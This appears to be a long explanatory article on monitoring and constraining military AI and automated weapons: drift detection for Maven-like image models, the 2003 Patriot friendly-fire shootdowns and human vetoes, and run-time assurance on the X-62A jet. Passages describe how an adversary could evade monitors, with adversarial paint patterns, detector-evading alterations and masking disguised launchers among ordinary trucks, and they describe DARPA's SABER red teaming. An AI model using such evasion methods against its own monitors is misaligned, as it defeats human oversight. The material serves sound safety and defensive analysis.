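The Pentagon's toolkit tells teams to monitor for drift but lets them choose how. Civilian developers watch for changes in the data as well as drops in accuracy, as Ultralytics' *Maintaining Your Computer Vision Models After Deployment* recommends. A hypothetical example is a drone's model that detects missile launchers and was trained mostly on pictures taken at an angle.

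The fastest check uses only the incoming images. Before fielding, engineers record the camera angle, the brightness and a numerical summary of the content of each training picture. They then set a limit on how unusual a picture may be, which only 1% of ordinary pictures exceed. In a batch of 200, about two should be over the limit. The monitor raises an alarm at ten, because ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one batch in 20,000. This calculation assumes 200 separate scenes. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so one unusual rooftop could put a whole batch over the limit. In the Air Force test, comparing camera angles alone would probably have flagged the new sensor before the model labeled any missiles.

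This check works without anyone knowing the right answers, but it detects unfamiliar pictures, which aren't always the ones the model gets wrong. A new lens could trigger a false alarm, while a burned-out tank on a familiar road might look ordinary enough to go unflagged.

The monitor can also track the model's average confidence. If it is usually 90% and falls to 70% over an afternoon, someone should investigate. This check would have missed the Air Force model's failure, because the model was 90% confident while getting three answers in four wrong.

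Adding a second model lets the monitor calculate a minimum error rate without any confirmed answers. If two models each assign one label per image and their labels differ on 40% of the images, at least one model is wrong on each of those images. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 40%, and the worse model is wrong at least 20% of the time. Agreement proves much less, since two models trained on the same desert footage may make the same mistakes in a jungle. A color camera and a thermal camera make a better pair because they fail for different reasons. A single model's labels can also be inconsistent, as the flickering in Somalia showed, and software could count those flickers.

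### Counting errors with a cumulative sum

The most direct check compares the model's answers with the truth. A few errors in a row may be chance, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding when errors suggest the model has gone wrong. One such rule is the cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory inspection.

Suppose the launcher model was wrong 5% of the time in testing, and its operators want to know if that has risen to 15%. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each time someone establishes the true answer, the score changes:

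- after an error, it rises by ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.0986
- after a correct answer, it changes by ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.1112
- if it would drop below zero, it goes back to zero

An error raises the score a lot because a model that is wrong 15% of the time is three times as likely to make one as a model that is wrong 5% of the time. A correct answer lowers the score only a little because the less accurate model is only slightly less likely to give one.

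The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(10,000), or 9.21. That threshold holds false alarms to no more than about one per 10,000 checked decisions on average, and in practice they are rarer. While the model is healthy the score stays low, since ten correct answers cancel one error. Once the error rate reaches 15%, the average change per decision is:

0.15 × 1.0986 − 0.85 × 0.1112 = 0.070

The score therefore takes about 131 decisions (9.21/0.070) to set off the alarm. By then the model has made about 20 errors, when six or seven would have been normal.

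The same calculation works for other changes, with the two step sizes worked out afresh each time:

| Change in error rate | Average rise per decision | Checked decisions before alarm | Errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | 0.0038 | about 2,450 | about 170 |
| 5% to 15% | 0.070 | about 131 | about 20 |
| 40% to 70% | 0.184 | about 50 | about 35 |
| 10% to 75% | 1.19 | about 8 | about 6 |

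The third row matches Bloomberg's figures for Maven and tanks, with and without snow. The last row represents the Air Force model, on the generous assumption that its 90% confidence was once accurate. The test would catch either drop in accuracy quickly, as long as someone supplied the correct answers. Slow drift is much harder to detect, and a model that gets slightly worse could make well over a hundred errors before the test caught it.

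### Why combat seldom supplies the answers

The 131 decisions include only those that somebody has checked. Kraus writes that on its busiest day in support of Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps passed on 267 possible targets with Maven's help. If analysts could check one in ten of them by the next day, the alarm would take about five days to go off. By then the corps would have passed on about 1,300 targets, some 200 of them wrong.

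The one-in-ten figure may be optimistic, because the enemy usually holds the ground and nobody can inspect the wreck. Analysts can study pictures taken after a strike, but if they use the same software, their analysis will have the same faults. In Ukraine, the models that couldn't recognize tanks also couldn't tell which ones were already destroyed. If the model misses a launcher in a forest, it draws no box around it, so nobody has a reason to check that spot.

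The system already records operators' approvals, but these are unreliable as the correct answers because operators may approve wrong detections. Kraus relays one officer's description of agreeing with Maven's detections in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." If operators approve two out of three wrong detections, a true error rate of 15% appears in the log as 5%. That matches the rate from testing, so the score stays too low to trigger the alarm.

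Careful reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they are right 84% of the time, like the soldiers in Bloomberg's figures, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. For simple yes-or-no detections, the apparent error rate then rises from 19.4% to 26.2% when the true rate rises from 5% to 15%. The alarm needs about 670 decisions to go off instead of 131.

The pace of targeting also leaves less time for review. GZERO Media (2026) reports that language models have raised the number of targets the system can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Manson told the outlet that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

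Even a prominent strike can go without an official explanation for weeks. On the first day of the US war with Iran, February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. They were still waiting for an answer later that month, Air Force Times reported.

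Early accounts of the strike on the school blamed people and outdated intelligence, not AI. If those accounts are right, a monitor on the image models would have missed the fault, because the fault was in a record that nobody had updated since the site became a school. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team, which investigates such strikes, from ten people to one.

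A unit can produce some of the correct answers for checking the model itself. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which an AI program suggested a decommissioned tank as a target and soldiers confirmed it. A unit overseas could park a few of its own vehicles under local trees and fly a drone over them each morning. It could also have a second analyst label a random sample of images without seeing the model's boxes, which would reveal misses as well as false detections. The parked vehicles won't look quite like the enemy's, though, and both methods use flights or analysts' hours that the software was supposed to save.

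### When the enemy alters the picture

Monitors that detect problems caused by snow may fail against an opponent who has studied them. An enemy can paint a vehicle with a pattern that makes a model misidentify it, and can try to choose a pattern that the monitor will also accept. In 2017, the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting altered images and defeated all of them by designing alterations to evade each detector. They altered digital images in a laboratory, which is much easier than fooling a moving drone with paint, but their results are a reason not to trust a detector that has been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

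The cumulative sum has a simpler weakness, which is that ten correct answers cancel one error. An enemy could send ten ordinary trucks past the drone for every disguised launcher. The model could then misidentify every launcher and the score would barely change, even if analysts later learned the truth about each one. Engineers can prevent this by keeping a separate score for each type of object, but launchers are rare, so their score would take a long time to reach the alarm threshold.

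*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a program page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says that researchers have typically tried attacks on AI systems in simulations or in settings far more controlled than a battlefield. According to the page, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown." DARPA also reports that the program's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, has said there is no well-developed way to assess the systems already in use for vulnerability to such attacks.

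SABER is meant to provide one. It is assembling a red team, which attacks its own side's systems, in this case ground vehicles and drones, to find their weaknesses. According to the military communications association AFCEA, the plan called for four months of preparation, then nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. The exercises were also meant to set baseline measures for attackers and defenders, for use in later comparisons.

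The test ground vehicle has color cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and the test drone has color and thermal cameras. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider effects on multiple sensors. This makes the exercises a fair test of disagreement checks, since a painted pattern that fools the color camera may leave the thermal image unchanged. The exercises could also show how easily an attacker can cause disagreement and make a healthy system stop. As of early December 2026, DARPA did not appear to have published any results from them.

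## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the limits of a human veto

The Patriot air-defense system is rule-based, not a learned system like Maven's image models, but it offers a well-documented case of commanders restricting an automated weapon in the middle of a war. After a Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Despite the restrictions, a Patriot shot down another friendly aircraft ten days after the first.

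A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where soldiers watch the tracks that the software has classified. Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defenses, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery won't fire unless an operator authorizes it, so doing nothing prevents a launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it in time. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

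The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use this mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Scuds, which came too fast for people to handle each step, and the Army left the war confident in the mode. Hawley argued for caution in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened."

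Even a rare labeling error could make many of Patriot's missile warnings false in Iraq in 2003, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Suppose the software labels every real missile correctly and mislabels one flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would then report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so 31% of missile warnings would be false. This error rate is invented, but the result is not far from what happened. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

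### The Tornado and the F-16

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado began its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew fired, and their missile killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough that the jet's descent met them. The Patriot crew then tried the one independent check they had, identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably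 in the power supply, that the jet's crew didn't know about.

The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled both modes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

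The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British board. ARI gives a figure of less than ten seconds and cites Hawley, but his paper contains no such number. The one-minute figure is probably more reliable, because the board had the jet's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. To veto the engagement, the crew only had to hold their fire. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been a missile, it could have destroyed their radar and killed them while they waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

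On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt no one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. There appears to be no public record of what its display showed or how long the crew had to act. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, the crew was in no position to veto a launch, and the pilot prevented one by hitting the radar.

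Other aircrews made "frantic calls" to airborne radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock, according to the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*. A veto like this from outside the battery works only if the pilot notices the lock and the message gets through in time.

### The new posture and the F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The radar and software kept running in automatic mode, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. In the terms used for AI systems, the commanders disengaged one function and left the rest on.

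On April 2, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his carrier after a mission over central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook his jet for a ballistic missile and told the battalion's command center, which also marked it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported the same thing, and each report made the other units more confident that the jet was a missile.

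In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) identifies the second battery as Echo, a unit he had traveled with as an embedded reporter. Citing unnamed Army sources, he writes that its display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command center, ordered the launchers brought to ready. Two missiles launched automatically, and White died.

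Hawley writes that the tactical director only wanted to get the batteries ready. The director either didn't know that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot it under pressure. In that mode, batteries that were ordered to get ready would also fire.

No public account gives the number of seconds the crews had. To veto the launch, they had to leave the launchers on standby while a missile seemed to be falling on them, or switch to semi-automatic mode first. After launch, they could still have aborted their own missiles. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls that hindsight bias, and Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

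### Why standby did not prevent it

The restriction meant that a single command both armed the launchers and authorized the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the same command would have armed the launchers and left the decision to fire for later. The commanders had added a human order to the process without changing how the system would respond to that order.

The second look also brought no new information. In the invented example above, 31% of missile warnings were false. If a second, independent sensor repeats only one in ten false warnings, requiring its confirmation cuts that share to about 4%. If the second radar makes the same errors as the first, the share stays at 31% and the crews only become more confident. On April 2, the confirmation came from other Patriot radars running similar software.

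Hawley and Central Command disagree about what those radars had detected. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars created a false missile track, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Riggs writes that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or a jet, but the missiles launched before anyone could check. That check would have exposed a mislabeled jet but might not have exposed a false track, because its calculated speed could match a missile's.

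People had noticed the false tracks weeks earlier. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait study what their screens showed as an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles, but an internal Army report found that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Investigators of White's death had little data because none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

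Riggs's sources also describe two vetoes that worked. About 100 miles to the south, officers at Alpha battery saw the other F/A-18 in White's flight reclassified from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire, but its officers did not fire because they no longer trusted the system.

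| Incident | What the crew saw | Time to decide | What a veto required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 23 | Anti-radiation missile heading for them, no IFF reply | About a minute | Holding fire | Two deaths |
| F-16, March 24 | Not public | Not public | Breaking the radar lock | Pilot disabled the radar |
| White's F/A-18, April 2 | Ballistic missile heading for them, confirmed by other radars | Seconds | Leaving launchers on standby, or aborting in flight | One death |
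| Second F/A-18, April 2 | Unknown track that became a ballistic missile | Longer, no figure public | Delaying despite an order to launch | No launch |
| False tracks, April 3 | 15 ballistic missiles at once | Not public | Holding fire | No launch |

### The later restriction and reforms

After White's death the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without an Air Force controller's specific approval for each shot. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but they didn't fire at anything else either. By luck, Iraq launched no more missiles that needed to be intercepted. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat.

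A launcher that holds its fire is safe for the pilots overhead, but not for the troops it is supposed to protect. Iraq did nothing to cause the shootdowns, but an enemy could exploit the need for permission to fire by jamming the link to the Air Force controllers, which could keep every battery waiting while real missiles came in. The rule requiring permission was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

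The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed badly in exercises for years. The Army added oversight to its chain of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that courses hadn't grown much longer and that soldiers still left the job before becoming fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events didn't follow the script.

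### What experiments show about intervention

Experiments can separate causes that occurred together in Iraq, though most of their subjects are civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task similar to the Patriot crews'. Participants identified aircraft, received advice attributed to either a human or an AI, and could then change their answers.

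People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. That suggests training could help, but the researchers measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so something else about the well-informed may explain their caution. The participants also didn't believe they were under missile attack.

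In two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), a total of 558 people decided whether figures in drone images were enemies or civilians and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was deliberately worthless. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in more than half of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second, even though they had independent information from looking at the images themselves.

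The effect is smaller among professional users. A 2012 review of medical decision aids by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled several studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians diagnostic advice from a language model. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The comparison group got good advice, which may have raised its scores, so the gap may overstate the harm of bad advice compared with no advice. Still, the training did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice.

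The largest body of evidence on how quickly people intervene comes from automated cars. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device such as a phone, and faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment or if the alert was a sound or vibration. Many of these experiments tested urgent situations. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over without time pressure, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

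These times understate how long a weapons crew would need. They measure when a driver first brakes or steers, not whether the driver has understood the situation. The car also usually alerts the driver to take over, whereas a Patriot crew got no such warning. Their alarm signalled them to shoot, and they had to work out for themselves that it was wrong.

People need more time to understand a situation than to react to it. In the laboratory study behind ARI's proposed five-second minimum, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed 34 people short traffic videos and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants' accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest video. Speed also distinguishes a jet from a ballistic missile, although a Patriot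 crew can read it as a number rather than judge it by eye.

### Is a veto without time or information only nominal?

ARI argues that under time pressure, supervisors come to approve whatever the machine proposes. Hawley comes close to agreeing. For about 20 years, he writes, systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control," a requirement nobody clearly defined. Developers and commanders treated it as met if there was a "warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

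Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, add that an operator may learn the results of a decision from the same system that prompted it. They give no data for this argument, but the experience of Echo's crew fits it. Riggs writes that seconds after the launch, the crew's radar showed a destroyed ballistic missile, and they celebrated.

The opposing view is that a veto fails because of how an organization trains its people and sets up its equipment, both of which the organization can change. Hawley also holds a version of this view. He wants crews who accept that the system makes mistakes, instructors who give them hard cases instead of rote drills, and developers who test designs with real operators while there is still time to change them. ARI's own remedy is to guarantee a few seconds for a veto, which also assumes that the veto can be restored.

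Time was clearly short in the case of White's F/A-18, and Alpha's officers used their extra time well. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, 12 times ARI's five-second pause, and fired anyway. A guaranteed pause helps people who have a reason to doubt the machine and a way to check it. ARI's pause would probably not apply to Patriot in any case, because ARI exempts defenses that can't wait.

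Nearly 20 years after the Defense Science Board named poor identification and poor sharing of information as the main problems, the Navy still had both in the Red Sea. On December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from the carrier it was protecting. It destroyed one, and its second missile passed a plane-length or two behind the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and that the link had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed and had marked the two jets as unknown. Someone on the radio told them to stop shooting, but the officer responsible for passing on such an order gave none for almost five minutes. The missiles were already in flight by then, though the ship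 had also targeted a third jet, which it didn't fire on.

Training does seem to help, at least when it includes cases where the system is wrong. Echo's officers held fire the day after the shootdown, and drivers in the takeover studies improved after a single experience. Both groups were reacting to a failure they had just seen. The doctors in Pakistan and the crews in the Army's later tests did worse when they weren't expecting the errors, and most errors in combat will be unexpected.

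Changes to the display cost less than months of training, and their effects don't fade. The 2012 medical review found signs that people over-rely less on a tool that gives them information than on one that gives them instructions. A Patriot screen could show a target's speed and altitude beside the missile symbol, with no tab to press, and mark which confirmations come from a different kind of sensor. A separate command for arming the launchers would have directly addressed the mistake of April 2.

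Slower default settings have a mixed record. Standby failed because of how it interacted with automatic mode, and the Air Force's approval rule worked only by giving up most of Patriot's purpose. Operators can also start giving extra confirmations out of habit. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine. It stopped so often with unexplained error messages that its operators got used to pressing P to proceed. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

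Returning the whole decision to people wouldn't end such mistakes either. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports, citing unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter is suspected. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on December 4 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. If those early accounts are right, both mistakes came from crewed aircraft, not automated batteries.

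The evidence therefore supports the critics when crews have only seconds and a single source of information, and their opponents when crews have a minute or more and something else to check. Crews facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles are in the first situation. Hawley accepts a high level of automation there, because operators who tried to approve each shot would be overwhelmed. People can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode and which parts of the sky it covers. After that, a stop would also have to be automatic to come in time.

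## The X-62A test jet and automatic fallback to simpler software

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California, uses to test experimental flight software. Since December 2022, that software has included machine-learning agents that fly the jet in mock air combat. If the jet gets too close to one of its limits, much older software automatically disengages the agent and steadies the aircraft.

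Automatic fallback to simpler software is a form of run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. A primary controller flies the aircraft, and it can be a neural network that nobody has proved safe. A monitor watches the aircraft's state and the primary controller's commands. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, takes over when the monitor predicts trouble.

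Automatic fallback is appealing because only the monitor and the backup need rigorous proof. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that proving an autonomous controller safe by conventional testing could take hundreds of billions of hours.

### The switching rule

Many times a second, the system repeats these steps:

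1. The learned controller reads the aircraft's state x (its position, speed, attitude and so on) and proposes a command d.
2. The monitor predicts F(x, d), the state the aircraft would be in a moment later if it followed that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the predicted state lies in the safe set S.
4. If it does, the command goes through unchanged. If it doesn't, the backup's command b goes to the aircraft instead.

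In symbols:

command sent = d, if F(x, d) ∈ S

command sent = b, otherwise

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives essentially this rule and calls it a Simplex filter.

The safe set, S, contains only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. This excludes some states that break no limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. As long as every command leaves the aircraft inside S, the backup can still take over safely at the next step, however bad the learned controller's next command is.

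### An altitude floor, worked through

Suppose an agent must stay above 10,000 feet. It is diving at 30 degrees at a steady 800 feet per second (about 545 miles per hour), so it loses 400 feet of altitude every second. The backup takes one second to roll the wings level, then pulls up at 5g. About 1g of that only holds the aircraft up, which leaves 4g to curve its path. The altitude lost before the jet levels out is roughly:

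speed × sin(dive angle) × 1 second + speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) / (4 × 32.2)

That gives 400 + 666 = 1,066 feet, so at this speed and angle the safe set starts at 11,066 feet. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the jet falls 40 feet between checks. At 11,140 feet the monitor predicts 11,100 feet, and the agent keeps control. At 11,100 feet it predicts 11,060 feet, which is outside the safe set, so the backup takes over. The jet levels out at 10,034 feet.

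The monitor takes control from the agent while the aircraft is still 1,100 feet above the floor and the agent has broken no rule. In terms of the time condition, the monitor cuts the time to decide to almost nothing and calculates in advance how long the aircraft needs to reach a safe state.

| Situation | Lost while rolling level | Lost in the pull-up | Safe set starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-degree dive, 5g pull-up | 400 ft | 666 ft | 11,066 ft |
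| 60-degree dive, 5g pull-up | 693 ft | 2,484 ft | 13,177 ft |
| 30-degree dive, jet 25% heavier, so only 4g | 400 ft | 888 ft | 11,288 ft |

The last row is the dangerous case if the monitor doesn't account for the extra weight. The monitor would still switch at 11,100 feet, and the jet would descend to about 9,812 feet, 188 feet below the floor. The monitor would have followed its rule correctly, but the rule can guarantee that the jet stays above the floor only if the underlying model of the aircraft is accurate.

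Designers can add a buffer for such errors, but the system will then interrupt the learned controller more often. A weak backup also leads to more interruptions, because it needs more room. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to recover some of that room by letting the system choose among several verified backups according to the conditions. In their path-tracking tests for mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose controller had learned by imitation.

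Designers must also decide when the monitor returns control to the agent. If it did so as soon as the jet was back inside the safe set, the agent could resume its dive at once, and control would switch between the agent and the backup several times a second. Many systems therefore keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the aircraft flying level or a person approving the handover.

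### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Operational F-16s have carried a backup of this kind since the fall of 2014, with a human as the primary controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery now and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g until the jet is clear.

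Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the problem in time, but only the student could act on the warning, and the student was unconscious.

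Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves, in which 13 pilots and 12 F-16s were saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into terrain and says the system can prevent 98% of them. Neither page gives a count of nuisance activations, in which the software pulls up although the pilot has the situation under control, and no such count appears to be public.

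F-16s had carried six earlier warning systems, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the accident rate hadn't changed. The systems often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or turned them off. Auto GCAS's designers wanted to avoid nuisance activations, so they ranked its three top-level requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the whole system off.

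To decide what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each pull-up, they measured the "time available," or how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the software takes over with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery is not a nuisance.

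Edwards AFB reports that testers have changed the system's trajectory predictions, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot controls since 2010 to widen protection and reduce nuisance activations. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so an automatic stop that activates too easily may end up providing no protection.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A, 2022 and 2023

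The X-62A's own backup is older than Auto GCAS. The Air Current describes a set of "safety trips," proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilizes the jet and gives control to a human safety pilot on board. The limits are set well within what an F-16 can handle, so the pilot has room to recover.

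The school upgraded the jet's computers in 2022 to run learned software but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially," and then slowly improve. The handover takes time, so the buffer has to cover that period as well.

The first agents flew that December. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that this was less than three years after the agency's agents were fighting only on computer screens. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that two programs shared 12 flights between December 1 and 16. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program practiced dogfighting against simulated opponents, and an Air Force Research Laboratory program practiced long-range combat.

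DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights for the DARPA program between December 2022 and September 2023. These may include some or all of the 12 earlier flights, so adding the two figures could count flights twice. By the end, the X-62A was dogfighting against a human-piloted F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

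The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time, and Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights. That is good evidence about the dogfights, but it doesn't cover the other flights or the automatic trips. How often those trips fired does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents rarely approached the limits or often triggered the trips.

The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. In December 2022, engineers could swap one program's agent for the other's in minutes. The laboratory's team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

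Testers would normally have to start over after an agent was retrained. On the X-62A they didn't have to prove each new agent safe to fly, because the case for safety relied on the trips and the safety pilot, and neither had changed. Gray said the school had rated all of these test flights "low risk," meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. This reasoning covers only flight safety, because a retrained agent could still choose worse tactics than its predecessor without triggering a trip.

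### Why the monitor and backup must stand apart

Ancel (2022), writing about drone safety for NASA, says that run-time assurance requires independent monitoring, and that the monitor must be simpler and less likely to fail than the system it monitors.

Suppose instead that an agent estimates its altitude from camera images and the monitor uses that estimate. If haze makes the estimate 2,000 feet too high, the agent will dive too low and the monitor will not detect the error. A learned backup trained on the same data could fail in the same haze. The monitor and backup would also change whenever engineers retrained the model, which would remove the advantage the X-62A teams had.

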